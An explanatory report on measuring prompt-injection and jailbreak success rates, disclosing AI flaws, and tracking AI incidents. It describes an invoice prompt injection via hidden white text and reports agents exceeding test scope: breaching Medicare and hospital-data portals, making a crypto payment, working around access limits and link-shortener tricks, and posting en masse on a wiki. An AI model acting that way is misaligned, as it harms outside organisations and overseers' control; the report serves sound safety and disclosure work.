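An attack success rate of 1.4% per attempt becomes about 13% over 10 attempts, 51% over 50 and 76% over 100, so readers can compare two rates only if both cover the same number of attempts. In a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a better result for the model than 1.4% per attempt, which would become 19% over 15 attempts.

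The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a tester sends ten messages in one conversation and only the last one works, the success rate is 10% per message and 100% per conversation.

When no attempt succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. To find an upper bound, a tester can ask how high p could be before a run of n failures became very unlikely, say 5%:

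(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Larkfield's 300 fresh attempts without a success give an upper bound of about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, Larkfield would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

The Decoder's headline is based partly on a zero of this kind. Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is counted once, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who tried 100 similar scenarios would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The result is good, but it cannot establish that the problem is solved, and some attacks in Gray Swan's broader test still worked (2.0%).

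Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real attackers break both assumptions because they adapt. They learn from each refusal, so their chance of success may rise. Once an attack works, they can repeat and share it, and the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. The 3/n bound has the same weakness because it applies only to further attempts of the kinds the testers made, while an attacker will look for kinds the testers did not try.

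The formula can also overstate the danger. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and been practically 100% by the 200th.

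A likely explanation is that some targets were broken early while others withstood almost every attempt. Suppose that half the targets have a success rate of 2.8% per attempt and the other half cannot be broken. The average is 1.4%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is only 47%, compared with 76% if every target had the average rate.

Testers should therefore measure the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the first-attempt rate. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 and also separated the results by setting and safeguard. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

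The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the product. A company can ban an account after repeated violations, although the attacker may open another. Someone who has downloaded an open model can try as often as they like.

### Comparing models with the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Attack success rates from separate exercises are rarely comparable. In an article on older models, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's report that it had prevented 96% of attacks in tool use with Fujitsu's finding that about 20% of tested attacks worked on GPT-5. VentureBeat acknowledged that the metrics and attacks differed, but still took the gap as a sign that Anthropic had hardened its agents more. The gap could also have appeared if Anthropic's tests used easier attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) attributes such problems to a lack of technical standards, which leaves each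 outside assessor to design and analyse its tests differently.

Gray Swan's tracker avoids this by using one method for many models. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes a rate for each model. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include attacks that take one message and attacks that take several. These are the rates for three models released in November 2026, with a calculation for ten independent attempts added:

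| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Chemical misuse, ten attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 44% |

Readers need to know the number of attempts to judge whether these gaps are real. With 1,000 independent attempts per model, the 0.9-point gap between Astra and Sol on chemical misuse would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it could be due to chance. The 4.3-point gap between Astra and Neon would have a margin of about 1.6 points, so it would clearly be real.

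Many of the attacks in Gray Swan's tests come from its past red-teaming contests, which makes the tests more like a benchmark. Models are easier to compare this way, but the tests mainly measure resistance to known attacks. The contests themselves remain open-ended. In the contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026, success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, so a model's reputation could not affect how hard they tried. The tracker's contest figures count each message as an attempt, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table.

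Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. As a result, readers can't check whether answering the requests would really help someone build a weapon, whether the grader counted useless answers as successes, or whether the attacks suit some models better than others. If contestants developed most of the attacks against one company's models, that company's newer models might look unusually weak, or unusually strong if the company had already trained them to resist those attacks.

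Readers have reason to want these checks because Gray Swan does business with AI developers. Kahn reported that the company tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, and that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October contest. An independent auditor could inspect the items confidentially. Gray Swan could also publish coded item-level results so readers could run paired tests.

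### How Anthropic and OpenAI describe their red teaming

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card mostly compares the model with earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

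Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Because the model is so capable, the company has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. The summary's paragraph on these safeguards doesn't give the number of testers, the hours they spent or the definition of "critical". Without these details, a reader can't tell how hard anyone looked for such a jailbreak. METR's outside tests of Opus 5.5 don't provide them, because they measured how well the model could do AI research.

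The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a much fuller account of one exercise. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, to see how much it added to their abilities. They generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training to refuse, and they had web search and research tools. They scored the help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights at the level of a world-leading expert). They also rated how feasible each scenario was.

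The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic plotted every rating, so readers can see this disagreement. But the experts rated scenarios they had produced themselves, and this account omits how many hours they spent. People who spend days on a plan may judge it too kindly, so separate judges would have made the ratings more convincing.

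Anthropic did use independent judges for another exercise in the same card, in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The judges could not reliably distinguish the plans of the plant disease specialists from those of the general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this because every team had the model.

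OpenAI generally publishes shorter cards. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. A short card makes it harder for outsiders to judge the testing, but it doesn't show that the testing was poor or the safeguards weak. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models, for example, have the lowest rates in the table of Gray Swan's results.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, because existing red-teaming methods do not scale and its latest models already do nearly as well as possible on common robustness tests. When the attacker is a model, a report should give its version and computing budget in place of the testers' skills and hours. The report should also state whether the developer trained the tested model against the same attacker. If so, a low attack success rate may mean only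 that the tested model has learned to resist that attacker, and the retest should use a different one.

### Red teaming as a show of diligence

A company can run and publicise a red-team exercise mainly to look careful. Michael Feffer and colleagues raised this concern in their 2024 paper "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" They found that people used the term for exercises with very different purposes, methods and consequences. A company could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a model without revealing much about what it had done.

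Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that red-teaming can become performative, and they think AI companies have narrowed its purpose. In their view, a red team should challenge the assumptions behind a plan from the beginning, but many AI companies only attack a model they have already built.

One proposal is to red-team at two levels. At the model level, testers look for faults in the model, as they do now. At the system level, a team with varied expertise questions the whole project at seven stages, from the first idea and design to maintenance and retirement. The team asks, for example, whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be able to do.

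In the Heron 2 example, Larkfield's testers tried to make the agent enter the wrong bank account, and the company responded with more training and a filter. A system-level team would have asked why the agent enters the bank account at all. If a member of staff entered it instead, this kind of attack on Heron 2 could not change the account, even if the model were easy to fool.

Majumdar and colleagues also want companies to record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused another. This is the easiest part of their proposal for outsiders to verify, because a company can publish what it fixed and how the retest went. Broader questions, such as "Does this problem need AI?", are harder to report because they have no success rate, and a company can hold a thoughtful discussion and then ignore its conclusions.

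Some other weaknesses they describe concern the testers. Most testing is in English, and few of the employees who do it have much training in law, history or other cultures. An English-only exercise would have missed any weakness specific to Heron 2's Spanish forms, on which the agent already did worse. Work with harmful material can also distress testers and make them less productive, which is a reason to report their hours without assuming that more is always better.

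Some evidence suggests that red teaming does more than reassure the public. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that AI laboratories have made their models substantially more robust since the first contest. But he sells red teaming, and the models might have improved for other reasons. A report on a particular exercise would provide better evidence if it recorded the testers' success rate before a fix, the fix itself, and new testers' success rate afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company need not fix every problem its red team finds, so the report should also list the problems the company decided not to fix and its reasons.

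## Disclosing a newly found flaw and getting it fixed

Red teams, academic researchers and ordinary users find flaws in AI systems. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of a system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, so the term covers jailbreaks, leaks of private data and agents that ignore the limits of their task. Publishing a flaw at once warns users, but it also shows attackers how to exploit it. Reporting it only to the developer avoids helping attackers, but then nobody else can tell whether the developer has fixed it. Software security researchers use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, then the public after an agreed time.

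### From discovery to publication

Suppose an accountant uses Heron 2, Larkfield's fictional form-filling agent. She notices a wrong account number on a refund form and traces it to an instruction in white text on a supplier's invoice. Larkfield's red team had looked for this kind of harm but had not tried white text.

She first checks that the flaw is real, because a single wrong number could come from a blurred scan. She runs a copy of the invoice with invented client details 40 times, and the agent enters the wrong account 6 times, or 15%. In 40 runs of the same invoice without the white text, it never does. A difference that large would be unlikely if the text had no effect.

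To let Larkfield repeat the test, her notes should contain the invoice and the usual details of a test record, including the model version and access route. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys reporting systems and proposes a new one, gives the example of Claude, which people can use through Anthropic's website, its developer interface or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Each product may have its own filters and standing instructions, so a developer who knows only the model's name may test the wrong product. Most existing forms have no standard field for anything beyond the model's name.

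Next she works out who else is affected. A payroll company may have built Heron 2 into its own product, and the same trick may work on other developers' agents.

She then reports the flaw privately. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, is a reasonable model. When a security engineer finds a flaw, a second engineer reviews the disclosure, and a programme manager keeps the records and deals with the vendor. OpenAI generally follows the vendor's own procedure. It prefers to use a security email address or a private report on GitHub, and by default it avoids public lists of bugs.

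The accountant and Larkfield also need to agree on a publication date, because without one a developer that would rather not fix the flaw could postpone publication indefinitely. Software researchers commonly allow about 90 days. A shorter period makes sense if attackers already know the trick, or if users can protect themselves, for instance by checking account numbers by hand. Larkfield may need longer if it has to retrain the model.

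When Larkfield announces a fix, she tests it. Twenty runs without a wrong account would be good evidence that something had changed, because at the old rate of 15% that would happen only 4% of the time. But if the fix had only cut the rate to 2%, it would happen about two-thirds of the time. She would need about 300 clean runs to conclude that the rate is below 1%, so it is more practical for Larkfield to do them and send her the results. The retest should also include variations, such as pale grey text or an instruction in Spanish. Majumdar and colleagues add that monitoring should continue long after an exercise ends, because users and threats change.

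Finally, she and Larkfield publish the affected versions, the success rate before and after the fix, the dates, and anything still unfixed. They may leave out the exact wording of the attack.

### What differs from ordinary software

A bug in an ordinary program usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but a flaw in an AI model may appear only in some runs, so the rate matters. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations.

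Someone who repeated that exercise three times would have had about a 49% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A developer that tries a reported flaw a few times and fails to reproduce it therefore has little reason to dismiss the report. If the behaviour appears in 21% of runs, the developer would need 13 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Fixes are also less certain. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and replace it, but AI developers usually train the model against the attack or add a filter, and either may only make the attack succeed less often. A fix can also cause new problems. If Larkfield blocked every document that contained white text, Heron 2 would reject invoices with a white company name on a dark background. If people have already downloaded a model, the developer cannot repair their copies.

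One flaw can affect many developers' models. When many ordinary programs share a faulty component, its maintainer can usually repair it for everyone, but nobody can do that for a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

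The channels for software bugs often don't accept these flaws either. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws, covers technical weaknesses that could compromise its systems, software or data. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. The policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements by a model and other problems with model behaviour, and directs people to separate channels for those. A flaw like the white text on the invoice is hard to classify under this policy because it works by influencing the model's behaviour but sends money to a thief, as an ordinary break-in might.

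### Where to send the report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps vendors and people who find software flaws deal with them. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

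The terms alone can confuse a newcomer. Security specialists call a set of conditions that could lead to harm a vulnerability, while safety engineers call it a hazard. An incident is an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy. These are seven of the 12 systems:

| System | Whose AI it covers | What people can report | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
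| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Google's | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI (content form) | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | Incidents | No | 15 | 53 |
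| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | All three kinds | Yes | 7 | 19 |

Of the 12, only 3 allow anonymous reports, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Anonymity matters most to people who might suffer for reporting, such as a developer's employees. One of the most useful facts for a recipient deciding what to fix first is whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will, but only the CERT and Google forms have a field for it.

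The reporting forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Recipients in the consultation wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, since they can do little with a vague report. Reporters wanted a form they could finish quickly, and a long one may keep them from reporting the flaw.

Longpre and colleagues propose a remedy called FLARE-AI, which is software for reporting flaws. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These yes-or-no answers determine which fields appear next. Only six fields are required, but the reporter can fill in up to 30. The software turns the answers into a standard file that other computers can read and sort. The reporter can download the file or have the software send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and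 incident databases. The software suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and by default it keeps no copy.

Someone who reports a flaw that affects OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models and also wants CERT's help would have to complete at least 30 required fields on four forms, with many fields covering the same facts. FLARE-AI would reduce that minimum to six fields.

Telling more people before a fix exists also increases the risk of a leak. If ten recipients each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Longpre and colleagues decided not to store reports in their system, partly because attackers could target a system that gathers reports of unfixed flaws. The finder of a dangerous flaw might send the full details only to affected developers and a short notice to everyone else.

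Nobody yet knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Longpre and colleagues left a comparison with existing systems to future research. They also note that some recipients may need more information than any single form can collect, and that FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office. Several organisations have promised to connect to FLARE-AI so that reports reach them, but they still have to read the reports and act on them.

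### Legal protection for researchers

Looking for flaws can break a company's rules or the law. AI companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation. The company could close the researcher's account, which might end the project. In a serious case, it could sue.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. These typically require researchers to use only their own accounts and data, stop once the flaw is clear and report it privately. A company's promise binds only that company, so a researcher who tries one attack on five developers' models needs five promises, and the terms may differ. If an agent under test gets into a hospital's website, the developer's promise doesn't protect the researcher from action by the hospital.

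In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it covers only work on security flaws, which may not include tests for bias or harmful advice.

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safe harbours for good-faith researchers are still essential, and that better reporting systems do not settle difficult questions of liability. Child sexual abuse material poses the clearest legal risk to people reporting flaws, because possessing or sending it may be a crime even when it is evidence of a flaw in an image generator. Few of the 12 reporting systems warn about this. FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and tells people which authorities to contact instead.

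### How often companies document a fix

Even a careful disclosure protects nobody if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often companies respond. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and other outside evaluators. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer and described problems that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

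The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers also found some documented effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

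The 86% figure may include flaws that companies fixed. A company would count as not having responded if it repaired a flaw without announcing it, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. Some companies have reasons not to announce a fix, since describing it can help attackers work out what the flaw was. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 when the study came out. If companies had fixed half of the 154 flaws counted as having no response, the true share of fixed flaws would be 57% rather than 14%.

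But outsiders cannot tell which of those figures is closer to the truth. A customer who reads an evaluator's warning about a model would have to rerun the test to find out whether the flaw is still there. Casper and his colleagues, who compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs. Developers could start more simply, with a public list of the findings they have received, each marked as fixed, partly fixed or rejected, with a reason.

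### Disclosures that led to changes

In a few cases, the public record shows a change after a disclosure. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

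On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework sets out which cases the company will report, how it will investigate them and what each report will contain. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

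This is fairly good evidence that publication by outsiders made a difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks but kept them secret while they dealt with an earlier incident, in which the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. If so, knowing about the problem was not enough to make OpenAI disclose it. However, the framework is voluntary, and it changed how the company reports misbehaviour rather than how its agents behave.

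OpenAI had said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI saw the wiki posts as more like a research finding than a breach, so it was partly right that a clear standard was missing.

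Changes also followed the UK institute's report on Mythos 5, published on August 4, 2026. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests. On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes better containment and monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. It is harder to credit publication with these changes, because the institute and Anthropic already knew about the incidents and might have acted anyway. But publication gave other testers a reason to check their own set-ups.

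### When developers report on their own agents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, dating from January to October 6. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the agent's written reasoning. In another incident, on June 26, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, and OpenAI did not discover this until September.

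The hospital case also shows how a test score can hide a flaw. A second model graded the agent's research, marking some answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag the break-in. A developer that trains a model on such grades may reward the behaviour it wants to prevent. OpenAI reported that it had since improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

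The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
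| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | By this date, the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 92 |

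The email was useful. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, listed what it had accessed, offered supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the model had seen patient records or personal information. But the company sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone began to deal with it. OpenAI could have telephoned as well, since its own agent had caused the breach.

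Both sides delayed, but OpenAI's delay was much longer. The company took 29 days to notify the agency after recording the breach. It had agreed to a five-day deadline in the EU, though that deadline may not apply to an attack on an Australian portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

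Australian officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which an agreed publication date is meant to prevent. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Anthropic's disclosures show why a developer should search more than once. The company found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. To publish quickly, it had an AI agent do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search done later. A simple scan of about 481 million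 transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected. Its wider search is reassuring, but the company used Claude to judge Claude's own conduct, so METR's independent review would be valuable.

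A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the impact as minimal, which readers cannot easily check without the names.

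Incident counts are a poor way to compare models from different companies. OpenAI's page lists individual cases, whereas Anthropic grouped its October cases into four kinds, and each company decides what is serious enough to report. As with red teaming, a short list may also mean only that the company didn't search thoroughly. To make the lists comparable, developers would have to publish how many transcripts they searched, how they searched them and what they counted as an incident.

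## Using published results to anticipate risk

Published test results can help people anticipate risks in future models. Successive models' scores on the same test show how fast an ability is growing. If a developer has said in advance which result would call for stronger protection, outsiders can see how close the latest model is to that result. When testers find a weakness or a dangerous skill in one model, people responsible for other systems know to check for it.

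Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches their users' computers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, to work backwards from such fixes and build attacks. The model compromised six recent versions of Firefox in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome, though a stronger model or better prompts might succeed. Phone and router software has the same delay, so the finding gives its makers a chance to shorten it before someone attacks their products this way.

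Developers can also use old findings to test their own new models. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that people had found in earlier testing periods.

### Building a series of scores

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many models on the same cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16.

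The average number of steps a model completes gives earlier warning than the share of complete attacks. If a model had to get all 32 steps right, with the same chance on each, it would finish about 3% of its attempts at 90% per step, about 19% at 95%, and about 72% at 99%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the numbers would differ, but a modest improvement can still take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding, with little warning for someone who saw only the success rates.

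Scores form a series only if the testers also put equal effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of each model. The institute gave GPT-4o up to 10 million tokens and Mythos Preview up to 100 million. Comparing their final results would mix the improvement in the models with the effect of a budget ten times as large. The institute avoided this by plotting the steps completed at every budget, so readers can compare all the models at 10 million tokens.

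Testing every model with the same token budget can hide progress. In the institute's May chart, which The Decoder reproduced, GPT-4o's curve flattened early, while the newest models' curves climbed steeply after the first million tokens. A tester who stopped every model at one million tokens would have missed most of the difference, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

Each score needs two dates, one for the model's release and one for the test, because testers sometimes go back to old models. Dates also show where a series has gaps. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models from March 2023 to September 2026, but none between November 2025 and June 2026, when several major models came out.

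Finally, a series needs a margin of error for each score. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the April figure. But if the two versions were equally good, with a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement came from Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The April version never solved it, and the May version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

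### How a change of protocol distorts a trend

Suppose a tester measures three models released four months apart. These are the success rates each would get under two token limits:

| Model released in | Limit of 10 million tokens | Limit of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 35% |
| May | 30% | 45% |
| September | 40% | 55% |

Under either limit, each model scores 10 points higher than the last. If the tester raises the limit only for the September model, the published series will be 20%, 30%, 55%, and progress will seem to speed up sharply. If the tester lowers the limit in September to save money, the series will be 35%, 45%, 40%, and readers may conclude that the ability has peaked.

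The remedy is to run at least one older model under both protocols. With both of the May model's scores, a reader could see that 15 of the 25 points gained by September came from the higher limit. Running several older models is better than running one, because a change in protocol can raise one model's score and lower another's, as EleutherAI's harness did with GPT-NeoX-20B and LLaMA 65B.

The institute's scores on expert-level hacking tasks show how easily this can confuse a reader. In April it reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. According to gentic.news, the institute later reported 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 therefore scored slightly below Mythos Preview's April result but slightly above its later one. The later comparison is safer because both figures come from the same report.

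Testers sometimes have to change a test because it has become too easy for current models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt test is more useful, but its scores should be charted as a new series, because adding them to the old one would make the model appear to have lost most of its skill.

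### Setting a threshold before the test

Readers can use a threshold to see which result matters. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute set itself the goal of deciding in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a launch date can nearly always find a reason to call a test unrealistic after seeing a bad result.

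*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, recommends that a model report state which results would show that the model has a dangerous capability and which would show that it doesn't. The report should also state what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong and how the developer expects models to perform in the near future.

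OpenAI's thresholds for hacking are public but contain no numbers. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Testers could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which targets are well protected.

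A numerical threshold would be easier to check, but testers have to allow for chance. Suppose a developer promises to restrict any model that breaks into a certain network in at least 3 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fall short of that threshold 38% of the time. If a single success were enough to trigger the restriction, the same model would avoid it only 3% of the time. The threshold for action should therefore be well below the dangerous level.

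### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

After April the institute built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it, built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

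| Published in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
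| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

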